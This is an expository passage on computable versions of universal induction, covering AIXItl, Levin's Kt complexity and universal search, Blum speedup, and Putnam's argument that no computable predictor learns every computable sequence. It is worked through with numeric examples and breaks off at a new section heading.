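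Hutter proved that, judged by these estimates, AIXItl does at least as well as any policy within the limits that has a short enough proof. Each cycle takes on the order of t·2^l steps, or about 10^15 for l = 40 and t = 1,000. Proofs are typically much longer than the policies they concern, and checking them beforehand takes on the order of l_P² · 2^(l_P) steps, or about 10^307 for l_P = 1,000 bits.

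Hutter acknowledges several gaps in the guarantee. A policy may choose good actions but take too long to justify a high estimate. Another may never overestimate but have no short proof of this. Because the agent can switch policies in every cycle, a policy may also have to continue a strategy that a different one began, like a chess player who takes over someone else's game. Hypothesis selection has a further gap because AIXItl selects a policy and never identifies the program that best explains the history.

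### Dropping the limits but keeping the guarantee

*Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (Katayama, 2019) removes the limits on both program length and running time. It draws environment programs from a language in which every program halts, such as a typed lambda calculus whose rules for combining functions exclude infinite loops. Such a language can express "run this Turing machine for t steps" for any t, so it covers Turing machines with every possible time limit.

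If programs have no maximum length, the agent has to average over infinitely many of them, but it only needs enough precision to choose an action. Suppose the shorter programs give action a an expected reward of 0.70 and action b an expected reward of 0.50, and all the longer programs together can change either number by at most 0.05. The agent can then choose a without running the longer programs. Katayama proved that the agent can calculate the value of each action to any precision. Exact ties could still keep it calculating forever, so Katayama adjusts the prior weights by tiny random amounts. The agent then reaches a decision in finite time with probability 1.

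"More powerful" here means that the agent can model a wider range of environments. Katayama treats AIXItl as if its limits applied to environment programs, but that better describes the mixture that Hutter found disappointing. The theorems don't show that the new agent would earn more reward than AIXItl.

Katayama also gives a good argument that programs that always halt are enough, without assuming a finite universe. The physical world can imitate a Turing machine over many steps, but we have no reason to think it completes an unlimited calculation between one action and the next observation. A program that carries out one step of a Turing machine per observation always finishes its next output, even if the machine it imitates never halts. Speed remains a difficulty, as Katayama concedes, because the agent must simulate its environment many times for each action and is unlikely to have as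 much parallel computing power as the environment.

### Limits that grow with the history

*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) discusses a predictor that Vladimir Vovk introduced in 1989. Its designer chooses two functions in advance, α and γ. The predictor covers sources for which a program can calculate the probability of an n-symbol history within γ(n) steps while reading only α(n) bits of its code. Vovk proved that if α is logarithmic, γ is polynomial and both are easy to compute, some predictor learns all these sources and runs in polynomial time.

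The logarithm keeps the number of candidates small. If α(n) is log₂ n, a history of 1,024 symbols allows 10 bits of code, and there are only 1,024 strings of that length. AIXItl's factor of 2^l has no such limit.

But the guarantee depends on the functions the designer chose. If γ(n) is n², a source may use a million steps on a history of 1,000 symbols. The guarantee doesn't cover a source that needs n³ steps, which would be a billion for the same history. Filan and colleagues note that for many polynomials larger than γ, the predictor fails on some of the sources those polynomials would admit. A larger γ would admit more sources, but every class with a fixed limit of this kind omits some computable sequence.

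### Choosing the cutoff

For programs of up to n bits that run without input, the perfect step limit is the longest running time among those that halt. But like the busy beaver numbers, this limit grows faster than any computable function, so no algorithm can compute a large enough limit for every n.

The difficulty arises even with short programs. A Turing machine with six states and two symbols has twelve rules. Each rule needs one bit for the symbol to write, one for the direction and three for the next state or the instruction to halt, so the table fits in 60 bits. One of these machines runs for more steps than the tower of powers described earlier and then halts. Any step limit that a physical computer could reach would exclude it.

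Chaitin's halting probability, Ω, would supply the missing limits. It is the probability that a universal machine fed random coin flips will halt, and it equals the sum of 2^(-|q|) over all programs q that halt. Anyone who knew the first n binary digits of Ω could calculate a limit high enough for every halting program of up to n bits to finish.

Suppose Ω begins 0.101 in binary, so it is at least 0.625 and less than 0.75. The agent dovetails all programs and adds up the weights of those that halt. A 1-bit program halts and adds 0.5, and then two 4-bit programs halt and add 0.0625 each, bringing the total to 0.625. If another program of three bits or fewer halted later, it would add at least 0.125 and push the total to 0.75 or more, which is impossible. So all the halting programs of up to three bits have already finished, and the longest time any program has run so far is a sufficient time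 limit. The agent would need more digits to cover programs that read its actions, because storing the actions takes extra bits.

The digits would also limit how much the agent misses among longer programs. In the example, the halting programs that have not yet finished weigh less than 0.125 in total. With n digits, they would weigh less than 2^(-n), so twenty digits would leave out less than a millionth of the prior weight. But no algorithm can produce the digits of Ω, since that would solve the halting problem. Dovetailing gives a total that rises toward Ω, but there is no general way to tell when a digit is final.

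A designer without these digits can still bound the weight that a cutoff misses. If the programs that have halted weigh 0.60 and those that provably run forever weigh 0.25, the cutoff misses at most 0.15. This bound is of limited use, because a program with a tiny prior weight may explain the history. If the best program within the cutoff is a lookup table with a score of 2^(-1000), a missing 30-bit program that fits the history would score 2^970 times as high.

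The alternative is to keep raising the cutoff. *A computable version of Solomonoff induction* describes an agent that runs each program for a limited time and caches the unfinished ones. Whenever none of its current programs fits the data, the agent tries a new program and runs each cached one for an extra second. If a deterministic program generates the observations, each search must end, because that program will eventually get enough time to finish unless another one fits first.

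If all programs produce their outputs promptly, the agent settles on the simplest correct one. If some programs are slow, it may not, because it returns to the cache only after all its current programs have made a mistake. The simplest correct program then stays in the cache forever if a longer, faster one keeps predicting correctly.

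## Counting computation time in the ranking

The designer chooses the cutoffs described so far, and has to do so before anyone knows how long the best program needs. An agent can calculate its own cutoffs if each program's score falls while the program runs, because it can then stop any program whose score is already too low to win. All programs start as candidates, including those that never halt, but the search still ends after a finite number of steps, and the agent then knows it has found the winner.

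### The score and Kt complexity

Let t(q, h) be the number of steps that program q needs to compute its output, or its probability, for the whole history h. The new score divides the old one by this number:

P(h|q) × 2^(-|q|) / t(q, h)

A program that never finishes takes infinitely many steps, so it scores zero. This rules out F and G, the two programs that kept overtaking each other as they refined their probabilities forever.

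In bits, the charge adds log₂ t(q, h) to a program's length and fit penalty, and the program with the lowest total wins.

If we consider only deterministic programs and write the observations as a string x, the lowest total is Levin's Kt complexity:

Kt(x) = min (|q| + log₂ t(q, x)), over all programs q that print x

The definition comes from Levin's *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (1984, online 2026). Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira point out in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) that, unlike K^t, this definition needs no time limit fixed in advance.

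Because the ranking uses the logarithm of running time, doubling the time counts the same as adding one bit of length. Suppose a program needs a 20-bit password. It can store the password, which makes it 20 bits longer, or try all 2^20 possibilities, which makes it up to about a million times slower and increases the time term by up to 20 bits. Storing and searching therefore give similar totals, apart from the code for the search and the time needed to check each guess.

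This penalty for computation time is mild. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* that measures like Kt permit exponentially long computations. A program that is 100 bits shorter than another can run 2^100 times as long and still get the same score.

Dividing by t(q, h) is not part of Bayes' rule. The divisor also grows as the history grows, so the new score isn't proportional to the probability of q given h. Speed priors include a similar penalty for computation time in an agent's beliefs, but here the penalty only affects which program the agent selects.

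### When the agent can stop a program

Suppose the incumbent has score s, and consider a candidate of L bits. The candidate's prior weight is 2^(-L) and its likelihood is at most 1, so if it finishes after t steps, its score is at most 2^(-L)/t. To beat the incumbent, this must be greater than s. Rearranging gives the stopping rule:

t < 2^(-L)/s

Once the candidate has run for that many steps without finishing, the agent can discard it, because it would lose whether or not it eventually halted.

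The rule also limits the candidates' length. Every program takes at least one step, so a program can win only if 2^(-L) is greater than s. This leaves finitely many programs, each with a finite step limit. The agent starts with the lookup table as its incumbent, since the table always finishes. Whenever the agent finds a better program, s rises and the remaining candidates' step limits fall. When every candidate has finished or reached its limit, the incumbent is the best program under the new score.

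Kt is therefore computable, unlike K. According to Goldberg and colleagues, exponential time is enough to decide whether Kt(x) is at most a given number, and nobody has proved that polynomial time is not enough.

### A worked example

On an invented machine, the lookup table for the earlier eight-observation history is 12 bits long and runs in 8 steps. Its total is 12 + log₂ 8 = 15 bits, so its score is 2^(-15), or 1/32,768.

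A 5-bit program can outrank the table only if it finishes in fewer than 2^(-5)/2^(-15) = 2^10 = 1,024 steps. A 10-bit program has to finish in fewer than 32 steps, and a 14-bit program in fewer than two. Programs of 15 bits or more cannot outrank the table.

We can bound the total work by counting every string of bits as a program. There are 2^L strings of length L, and each gets at most 2^(15-L) steps, so each length accounts for at most 2^15 = 32,768 steps. Lengths run from 1 to 14, so the total is at most 14 × 32,768 = 458,752 steps.

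Suppose the agent finds a 7-bit program that prints the history in 16 steps. Its total is 7 + 4 = 11 bits, and its score is 2^(-11). The limit for a 5-bit program falls from 1,024 steps to 64, and the agent can rule out programs of 11 bits or more. The ten remaining program lengths require at most 2^11 = 2,048 steps each, so the bound falls to 20,480 steps.

| Program length | Must finish in fewer than this many steps to beat the table | To beat the 7-bit program |
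|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 2,048 | 128 |
| 5 bits | 1,024 | 64 |
| 7 bits | 256 | 16 |
| 10 bits | 32 | 2 |
| 11 bits | 16 | Cannot win |
| 14 bits | 2 | Cannot win |
| 15 bits | Cannot win | Cannot win |

Suppose the machine also has a 4-bit program that prints the history in 10,000 steps. It is the shortest of the three, so it would win if programs were ranked by length alone. The charge for time, which also ends the search, changes the winner: it raises this program's total to 4 + 13.3 = 17.3 bits, which is worse than even the lookup table's. The agent stops the program at 2,048 steps, or at 128 if the agent has already found the 7-bit program, and never discovers that the 4-bit program would have reproduced the history.

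The agent ranks stochastic programs by the same total. A 6-bit program that takes 16 steps and gives the eight observations a joint probability of 1/8 has a total of 6 + 4 + 3 = 13 bits, which is better than the table but worse than the 7-bit program. The agent can often stop such programs early, because a program's likelihood never rises as it processes more observations. If a 5-bit program gives the first observation a probability of 1/4, its final likelihood can't exceed 1/4, so its limit drops from 64 steps to 16.

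The order of the search affects how many steps the agent runs but, except in ties, not which program wins. An agent that runs the shortest programs first, each up to its full limit, could spend 6 × 32,768 = 196,608 steps on programs of one to six bits before it starts the 7-bit program. The bound of 20,480 steps applies only once the agent has the better incumbent.

A schedule that Filan and colleagues describe avoids most of this waste. In phase i, it runs every string q of up to i bits for 2^(i-|q|) steps. A program finishes in phase i if its length plus the logarithm of its running time is at most i. The 7-bit program therefore finishes in phase 11, when it gets exactly 16 steps. Phase i takes i × 2^i steps, so the first eleven phases take 40,962 steps, even though the agent restarts every program in each phase.

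After phase 11, any program that hasn't finished has a total above 11 bits. The agent can therefore stop as soon as the phase number reaches the incumbent's total. It doesn't need the lookup table for this, because the phases will eventually reach a program that works.

Counting every string as a program makes these bounds larger than necessary. If the agent can restrict its search to a prefix-free set, the programs' weights sum to at most 1 by Kraft's inequality. Each program's limit is its weight divided by s, so the limits sum to at most 1/s, which is 32,768 steps with the table as the incumbent and 2,048 with the 7-bit program. Levin proved a similar result, that an algorithm can list all the strings whose Kt complexity is n in a time that grows exactly as fast as the exponential of n, and that no other measure improves on Kt in this respect by more than a constant factor.

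### Which charges are enough

The logarithm is only one possible penalty for computation time. Let c(t) be the penalty, in bits, for a program that runs for t steps. The search will end if c is computable, never decreases and grows without bound.

The proof is the same as before. If the incumbent's total is B bits, an L-bit program can beat it only by halting at a step t for which c(t) is less than B − L. The agent calculates c(1), c(2), c(3) and so on until it reaches a value of at least B − L. Because c never decreases, the program can't beat the incumbent by halting at that step or later.

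Different charges can select different programs. The totals for the three deterministic programs in the example are as follows, in bits:

| Charge for t steps | Lookup table (12 bits, 8 steps) | 7-bit program (16 steps) | 4-bit program (10,000 steps) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 7 | 4 | 4-bit program |
| log₂ log₂ t | 13.6 | 9 | 7.7 | 4-bit program |
| log₂ t | 15 | 11 | 17.3 | 7-bit program |
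| t | 20 | 23 | 10,004 | Lookup table |

With a penalty of one bit per step, the agent does much less computation but prefers storing the data in a table to finding a pattern in it. With the double-logarithmic penalty, it chooses the same program as with no penalty, and its search is certain to end. But a 5-bit program could then run for almost 2^384 steps, about 4 × 10^115, before the agent could reject it in favor of the table, so the search could still be too long to carry out.

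A time penalty with an upper limit does not work. Suppose the penalty for running t steps is log₂ t bits, capped at 10 bits, which it reaches at 1,024 steps. A 4-bit program that is still running at that point has a total of 14 bits, less than the table's 15. Its total will never rise again, so the agent would have to let it run indefinitely.

No algorithm can find the winner for every history. The time penalty for the shortest program for x is at most 10 bits, so the winner's total is at most K(x) + 10. The winner's length is therefore between K(x) and K(x) + 10, and an algorithm that found the winner for every history would compute K to within 10 bits, which is impossible.

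The Berry argument rules this out too. Suppose the earlier 1,021-bit program has only estimates that may be up to 10 bits too high. It can search for the first string with an estimate above 2,010 and will still print a string whose true complexity is above 2,000 bits. The same contradiction arises if the maximum error is 10,000 bits or any other constant, because the program can always search for a more complex string.

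The penalty for running time also has to be computable. Suppose the penalty is n bits once a program has run for more steps than the n-th busy beaver number. This penalty grows without bound, but so slowly that the time limits for the programs would be busy beaver numbers, which no algorithm can calculate in general.

The choice of machine matters more for computation time than for program length. *Fundamentals of Computing* (Levin, 2020) compares how machines test whether the second half of a string repeats the first. A Turing machine must move its head back and forth between the halves, so its running time grows with the square of the string's length. A pointer machine can keep direct links to distant places in its memory, so its running time grows in proportion to the length. For a string of 1,000 symbols, the Turing machine takes roughly a million steps and the pointer machine roughly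 a thousand. The base-2 logarithms of these times are about 20 and 10 bits.

Switching machines changes a program's length by at most a constant, but it can change the time penalty by an amount that keeps growing with the running time. In his 1984 article, Levin limits this problem by considering only one type of machine. Some universal machine of that type makes Kt as small as possible, up to an added constant.

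### Levin's universal search

Levin had already used the same tradeoff between length and time in 1973, in a method for solving problems whose answers are easy to check, such as factoring. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some work, but checking the answer 89 × 97 takes only one multiplication.

Universal search gives each program p a fraction 2^(-|p|) of the computing time, where |p| is the program's length in bits, much as the parallel approximation of Solomonoff's mixture does. The search checks each answer a program outputs and stops at the first correct one. Hutter (2002) explains in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* that the search takes at most 2^|p| times as long as p would need to find and check the answer alone.

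This factor depends on the program but not on the number to be factored. Universal search is therefore as fast as the best factoring program, up to a constant factor, even if nobody knows what that program is. For a 30-bit program, the constant is about a billion.

The programs can also be run one after another. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) gives a sequential version, which runs each program p for at most T × 2^(-|p|) steps, then doubles T and starts again. Another version in Hutter's paper gives steps to programs in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. The first program gets every second step, the second gets every second remaining step, and so on.

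Universal search accepts any correct answer, whatever program produced it. For factoring 8633, a program that just prints "89 and 97" is as good as a general factoring method if it finishes first, even though it would fail on every other number. But an agent choosing a hypothesis needs the program itself, because it will use that program to predict the next observation.

The two searches coincide if the problem is to print a known history. Checking a program then means comparing its output with the history, and the first program to pass minimizes Kt, as *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) points out. On the invented machine, if we ignore the time for checking, the 7-bit program finishes after the search has taken 2^7 × 16 = 2,048 steps. The lookup table would need 32,768 steps and the slow 4-bit program 160,000. The base-2 logarithm of 2,048 is 11, which is the 7-bit program's Kt. *Algorithmic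 Information Theory* uses this relationship to explain that Kt is computable because it is the logarithm of the search's running time without the checks.

The correspondence does not hold for stochastic hypotheses. Suppose a 3-bit program treats every observation as a fair coin flip and finishes in 8 steps. It would be the first to finish, after 64 steps of the search. But it gives the eight observations a probability of 1/256, so its total is 3 + 3 + 8 = 14 bits, three more than the 7-bit program's. Because no quick check can show that a probability is the best available, the agent has to keep the coin-flip program as its incumbent and continue searching until the stopping rule has ruled out all remaining programs.

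The stopping rule nevertheless divides time in the same way. An L-bit program gets at most its prior weight, 2^(-L), times 1/s. *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) applies this principle to a sequence of problems, giving each program at most its probability times the total search time. After solving one problem, the system can reuse the successful code, which makes programs built from that code more probable in later searches. The system used this method to learn to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, for any number of disks. The shortest solution for n disks has 2^n − 1 moves, so storing every move quickly becomes impractical as n grows.

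### When the selected program never settles

The time-charged search gives a definite answer for the history so far, but the next observation can change it. The change is harmless if, for example, the old and new programs both print the observations correctly forever. Suppose one such program takes n² steps for the first n observations, and another is 20 bits longer but takes only n steps. Running time adds 2 log₂ n bits to the first program's total and log₂ n bits to the second's, so the second ranks higher once log₂ n exceeds 20, after about a million observations. On a machine that squares all running times, it would rank higher after 1,024.

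Ranking by length alone is more stable than ranking that also counts computation time. If a 100-bit deterministic program generates the observations, only programs of 100 bits or fewer can rank above it. There are finitely many of these, and each incorrect one is permanently eliminated at its first wrong or missing observation. The shortest correct program therefore ranks first from some point on, though no agent can identify it with certainty. If the ranking also counts computation time, longer programs can still overtake shorter ones as the history grows, so the top-ranked program may never stop changing.

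The clearest demonstration uses a theorem that the computer scientist Manuel Blum published in 1967. As Levin states it, there is a computable function with values 0 and 1 such that any program computing it in t steps can be replaced by another that needs only on the order of log t steps. The same is true of each replacement, so no program for the function is even approximately the fastest. The logarithm can also be replaced by any computable function that grows without bound, however slowly, so the speedup can be as large as one likes.

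Since the values are 0 and 1, the values for 1, 2, and so on form a sequence of bits. However, the theorem concerns the time to compute one bit, while the penalty here depends on the time to print all the bits so far. A program that computes each bit quickly still has to compute n of them, so it isn't obvious that the speedup applies to the total time.

It survives for a suitable choice of sequence. Blum's general version lets the speedup depend on n as well as t, so we can choose a sequence for which any program that computes the n-th bit in t(n) steps has a replacement that needs at most log₂ t(n) − n steps, for all but finitely many n. A number of steps can't be negative, so t(n) must be at least 2^n for all those n.

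The argument then runs as follows:

1. Take any program that prints the whole sequence in order, and let T(n) be its time for the first n bits. It can also compute the n-th bit alone in about T(n) steps, by discarding the earlier ones.
2. By the theorem, another program computes the n-th bit in at most about log₂ T(n) steps.
3. Running this second program on 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n prints the whole history in at most about n × log₂ T(n) steps. The finitely many exceptions add only a fixed number of steps.
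4. Since T(n) is at least about 2^n, n is at most about log₂ T(n). The new time is therefore at most about (log₂ T(n))².

If the original program's time penalty is a million bits, the new program's is about 40. The new program may be much longer, but its extra length is fixed while its time advantage grows without limit, so it eventually ranks above the original permanently. The same is true for every program that prints the sequence correctly, and every incorrect program is eliminated at its first mistake. So no program stays selected forever, although each search selects a definite winner.

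Hutter's 2002 paper shows how to avoid endless speedups when the function is known in advance. Given one program for the function, the algorithm searches for proofs that other programs compute the same function and runs the fastest one it has found. Its running time is within a constant factor of that of any program with such a proof, apart from an added constant. On Blum's sequence, a program much faster than Hutter's algorithm must exist, so that program has no such proof. An agent with only a history can't use the method directly, because it has no definition of the whole sequence to compare programs with.

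*Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* (2016) notes that Blum's function is artificial, and nobody should expect an everyday history to behave this way. In the example, lookup tables also come to rank above all the correct programs long before those programs finish overtaking one another. The theorem applies to the faster program too, so that program needs at least about 2^n steps and the original needs at least about 2^(2^n). The original's time charge is then at least about 2^n bits, while a lookup table stores only n bits.

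So slow computation alone can prevent the selection from settling, even if no large speedup exists. A result by Michael Rabin, which Levin calls the compression theorem, gives sequences whose n-th bit can be computed in on the order of 2^(3n) steps but not substantially faster. After 1,000 observations, running time adds about 3,000 bits to a correct program's total. A lookup table's total is 1,000 bits for the data, about 10 for its running time and a small fixed amount for the rest. The table therefore ranks ahead of the correct program by nearly 2,000 bits, and the gap widens with every observation.

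A smaller penalty on computation time leaves the same problem for sequences that take longer to compute. For any computable penalty that grows without bound, there is a computable sequence that takes so long to compute that every correct program eventually ranks below a lookup table. The agent keeps finding the best program for its current history, but that program always fails at some later observation.

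## Why no computable learner succeeds on every computable sequence

The agent that penalizes programs for running time always finds the best-scoring program for its current history, but on some sequences that are slow to compute, every program it selects fails at a later observation. Skeptics about universal induction think that nothing, including a milder penalty or a different kind of search, could solve this problem. In their view, every change that makes induction computable also makes it fail on some computable sequences, so no computable learner is universal.

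The arguments are easiest to follow without actions and with only two possible observations, 0 and 1. A sequence is computable if some program prints it bit by bit forever. A predictor is a program that takes the history and outputs either a prediction of the next bit or probabilities for it. It learns a sequence if it makes finitely many errors or, when it outputs probabilities, if the probability it assigns to the correct next bit approaches 1.

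### Putnam's construction

Hilary Putnam published the central argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap, who was looking for formal rules for how strongly evidence supports a prediction. As Sterkenburg explains, Putnam required a universal method to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern. Putnam proved that no method meets both conditions.

The original proof was fairly involved, but a short recipe gives the same result:

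1. Run the predictor on the history so far, which is empty at the start.
2. Output the bit that the predictor considers less likely. If both have probability 1/2, output 0.
3. Add this bit to the history and return to step 1.

If the predictor is computable and always halts, this recipe is a program, so the sequence it prints is computable. But the predictor never gives the actual next bit a probability above 1/2, so it never learns the sequence.

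Laplace's rule of succession, for example, gives a 1 the probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) after n observations that include k 1s. This probability starts at 1/2, so the recipe outputs 0. The probability then falls to 1/3, so the recipe outputs 1, which brings the probability back to 1/2. The recipe continues to print 0, 1, 0, 1 forever. This pattern is very simple, but the rule's predictions stay near 1/2.

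The predictor loses at least one bit per observation on such a sequence, or at least 1,000 bits after 1,000 observations, while a program that prints the sequence has zero loss. A predictor that outputs definite bits does even worse because it is wrong every time. If a computer can only approximate the probabilities, the recipe can still choose a bit whose probability is certainly below 0.51, so the predictor does hardly better than a coin toss.

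A programmer could add a special case for alternating bits, but the improved predictor is a new program, and the recipe then prints a new sequence that defeats it. Nor does it help to start from a long list of patterns. Suppose a computer can generate a list of programs that each print bits forever, beginning with these four:

| Program | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
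| Always 1 | 1 | **1** | 1 | 1 |
| Alternate, starting with 0 | 0 | 1 | **0** | 1 |
| 1 at square numbers, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **1** |

The bits on the diagonal are 0, 1, 0, 1. Flipping each gives 1, 0, 1, 0, which differs from the first program's output at bit 1, from the second's at bit 2, and so on. The flipped diagonal is computable but isn't on the list. So no computer can generate a list of never-ending programs that covers every computable sequence. This is why nobody can compute the plain average over all computable probability distributions.

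The time-charged agent needs a small change before Putnam's recipe applies to it, because the program it selects has printed the history but may never print another bit. The agent can instead search twice, once for the best program for the history followed by 0 and once for the history followed by 1, and predict the bit whose best program scores higher. Both searches end, so the agent always makes a prediction, and the recipe then gives a computable sequence on which it fails.

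### The escape through programs that may stop

Solomonoff's theory, in Levin's formulation, avoids the diagonal argument by including programs that stop printing. A computer can't list exactly the programs that print forever, but it can list all programs. If the fifth program never prints a fifth bit, a program that flips each bit on the diagonal waits forever for that bit. It then doesn't produce an infinite sequence, so there is no contradiction.

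For probabilities, the corresponding objects are semi-measures, which can reserve some probability for the sequence ending. Solomonoff's mixture M is a semi-measure that a program can approximate from below. For any other such semi-measure, M gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. M seems to meet weakened versions of both of Putnam's conditions because it matches every member of its class and belongs to that class.

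But a predictor has to output the probability of the next bit, and Leike and Hutter showed that no program can approach M's predictions from below. Sterkenburg gives a short proof. Suppose a program could. Starting with a history of 1s, we add more 1s until the program's estimate of the probability of another 1 exceeds 1/2. This must happen eventually, because M learns the computable sequence "all 1s". Since the estimates never fall, M's true probability is also above 1/2. We then add a 0 instead, and start again with more 1s.

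The resulting sequence might begin 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0. It is computable, and M gives the wrong bit a probability above 1/2 infinitely often. But M learns every computable sequence, so the supposed program cannot exist.

Defenders of a universal predictor could allow predictors that are only limit-computable. But a halting oracle can determine what such a predictor's estimates converge to, so Putnam's original construction can be repeated using that oracle. The resulting sequence is limit-computable, so some limit-computable predictor gets every bit right, while the supposedly universal one fails. Sterkenburg notes that similar arguments rule out a universal predictor at every higher level of the standard hierarchy of uncomputable problems.

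M still learns every computable sequence. In *Universal Prediction*, Sterkenburg (2018) calls this kind of success universal reliability and distinguishes it from universal optimality, which means doing about as well as any other possible method on any data. M isn't optimal among predictors that are as hard to compute as its own predictions.

One could still call M the best compromise between Putnam's two conditions, since it is nearly computable and covers only slightly more than it needs to. Sterkenburg replies that one could just as well say it fails both. This reply seems right for an agent that has to predict before the next observation arrives.

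### Every computable predictor has a time limit

Putnam's recipe finds one sequence that a given predictor fails to learn. Results from the 1970s go further and describe what predictors can learn.

If a predictor always outputs a bit and makes its last error on a sequence at observation 40, then every later bit equals its prediction. The sequence consists of those first 40 bits followed by the predictor's outputs, each of which becomes part of the history for the next prediction.

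A computer can list every finite starting string (the empty string, 0, 1, 00, 01 and so on) and extend each one with the predictor's own predictions. Every sequence the predictor learns is on the resulting list. For example, a predictor that always repeats the last bit extends 01 to 0111... and 10 to 1000.... It learns exactly the sequences that eventually stop changing.

Every program on this list computes each of its bits in finite time, because the predictor always outputs a prediction. Let T(n) be the longest time that any of the first n programs takes to compute its n-th bit. A computer can calculate T(n) by running those n programs until they finish. The 5,000th program, for example, computes its n-th bit within T(n) for every n from 5,000 on. So every sequence that the predictor learns has a program that computes the n-th bit within T(n) for all but finitely many n, even if the designer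 never chose a time limit.

Conversely, for any computable time limit T, a single computable predictor makes only finitely many errors on each sequence that has a program that eventually stays within T. A computer can list every combination of a program, a number m of early bits and a number k of steps. The program gets k steps for each of the first m bits and T(n) steps for each later bit n, and the computer substitutes a 0 whenever the program takes too long. Every item on the list therefore produces bits forever, and every sequence with a program that eventually stays within T is on it. The predictor uses the first item that agrees with the history. It always finds one, because the list includes every finite history followed by 0s. Each error eliminates an item for good, so if the correct sequence is in position 5,000, the predictor makes at most 4,999 errors.

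Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), in *Learning Recursive Functions*, call this equivalence the Extrapolation Theorem. They credit it to Barzdiņš and Freivald in Riga, whose work on the subject includes *On the prediction of general recursive functions* (1972). The theorem concerns learners that always answer, output only total programs and eventually settle on a correct one. Such a learner exists for a class of functions if and only if there is a single computable time limit within which each function in the class can be computed on all but finitely many inputs. Barzdiņš proved separately that predictors of the next value can handle exactly the same classes.

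The two researchers also found that a predictor makes far fewer errors if it takes a majority vote among the items that still agree with the history. Each error eliminates at least half of the voters. Because the list is infinite, the predictor votes block by block, using blocks such as items 0 to 4, 5 to 16, and 17 to 256, and moves to the next block when the current one is empty. If the correct sequence is in position one million, the predictor makes at most 62 errors, compared with up to about a million if it always uses the first match. Voting reduces the number of observations needed, but not the amount of computation. Podnieks (1977), in *Computational complexity of prediction strategies*, proved that predictors with at most log₂ n errors on the n-th item need on the order of 2^(2^(cm)) steps for prediction m, where c is a constant.

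The limit on computable predictors that output bits also applies to those that output probabilities. Another program can estimate such a predictor's probability for a 1 to within 0.1, then predict 1 if the estimate is above 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Once the original predictor gives the correct bits probabilities above 0.6, the rounded predictions are all correct. The original therefore can't reach that confidence on every computable sequence, because no program can eventually predict all of them correctly.

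Any computable predictor can therefore succeed only on sequences that can be computed within some time limit. Banning open-ended loops, cutting programs off and penalizing long running times are different ways of setting that limit. A predictor may still fail on sequences that are quick to compute, as Laplace's rule does on alternating bits.

### When a selected program can settle

Lenore and Manuel Blum proved a related theorem in 1975 about learners that select programs. Zeugmann and Zilles state it for learners that accept data in any order and always return a program that agrees with all the data so far. Such a learner can settle on correct programs for a whole class of functions if and only if a computable time limit covers the class. This limit may depend on the function's value as well as its input. If there are only two possible values, the larger of the two limits for each input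 is an ordinary time limit that depends only on the input.

Suppose an agent receives bits in order, its search always ends with a program that reproduces the history, and it eventually settles on program q for some sequence. Before each observation, the agent can run its search on both possible extensions of the history. Once it has settled, it selects q only for the correct extension, because q doesn't reproduce the other one. The agent can therefore predict whichever bit would leave its selection unchanged. This makes it a predictor that always answers and learns the sequence, so it has a hidden time limit.

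A better charge may let the time-charged agent's selections stabilize on more sequences, but no search that always ends with a program for the history can stabilize on every computable sequence.

### Predictors that sometimes never answer

This limit applies only if the predictor must always answer. Without that requirement, as Belot describes in *Mechanical Turkeys*, Podnieks found a predictor in 1975 whose error rate falls to zero on every computable sequence. Given n observations, it dovetails the programs numbered up to log₂ n until one of them reproduces the history and prints another bit, and then it predicts that bit.

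Suppose program 10 generates the observations. The predictor may fail during the first 2^10 observations, before it considers program 10. After that it always gets an answer, and each error eliminates one of the programs it has considered. After a million observations, it has failed at most 1,024 + 20 = 1,044 times, about once per thousand observations.

No computable predictor makes only finitely many errors on every computable sequence. If one did, we could run it on all finite extensions of the history in parallel until it answered on one of them, add the opposite of its answer to that extension, and repeat. Each search would succeed because the predictor would eventually have to answer if the history continued with 0s forever. The resulting sequence would be computable, and the predictor would make infinitely many errors on it, although they might be far apart.

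Podnieks's predictor may run forever on a history that none of the programs under consideration reproduces. A deadline with a default answer would ensure that it always answers, but Putnam's recipe could then make it wrong at every step.

Belot also shows that a computable Bayesian learner can imitate any predictor of this kind and still always give a probability. It starts with a probability of 1/2 for a 0 and, if the imitated predictor answers, moves this slightly toward the predictor's answer. The change is smaller the longer the answer takes, and for an answer that takes 1,000 steps it is 10^(-1001). With a change that small, the learner favors the correct bit, but its loss is still practically one bit per observation, the same as if it always assigned 1/2. To become confident, it would need a hidden time limit.

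### How strong an oracle would have to be

In *Inductive inference and unsolvability* (1991), Adleman and Blum measured how much uncomputable help a learner needs to settle on a correct program for every computable function. A halting oracle is enough, because the learner can use it to find the first program that reproduces the whole history. They proved that the learning task is strictly easier than the halting problem. It is exactly as hard as deciding in the limit, with finitely many revisions, whether a program is total.

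Such help would supply the time limit that no computer can calculate. For observation n, the learner runs each of the first n programs until it prints its n-th bit or until the current verdict on that program is "not total". One of these must happen, so the learner can take the longest of these running times as its limit. If a program is total, the verdict on it eventually settles on "total", and from then on the limit is at least as long as the program needs. For each computable sequence, the limit is therefore eventually long enough, and the learner can go through its list as before.

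Fortnow, Gasarch and colleagues add in *Extremes in the Degrees of Inferability* that a learner cannot do this task with finitely many questions to a halting oracle, because it has to keep checking its selected program against new data. If the number of questions is capped in advance, no oracle is strong enough. But much weaker oracles can help a learner that may keep switching among correct programs forever. Some are so weak that a halting oracle could determine which programs using them will halt.

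### Powerful predictors are complex

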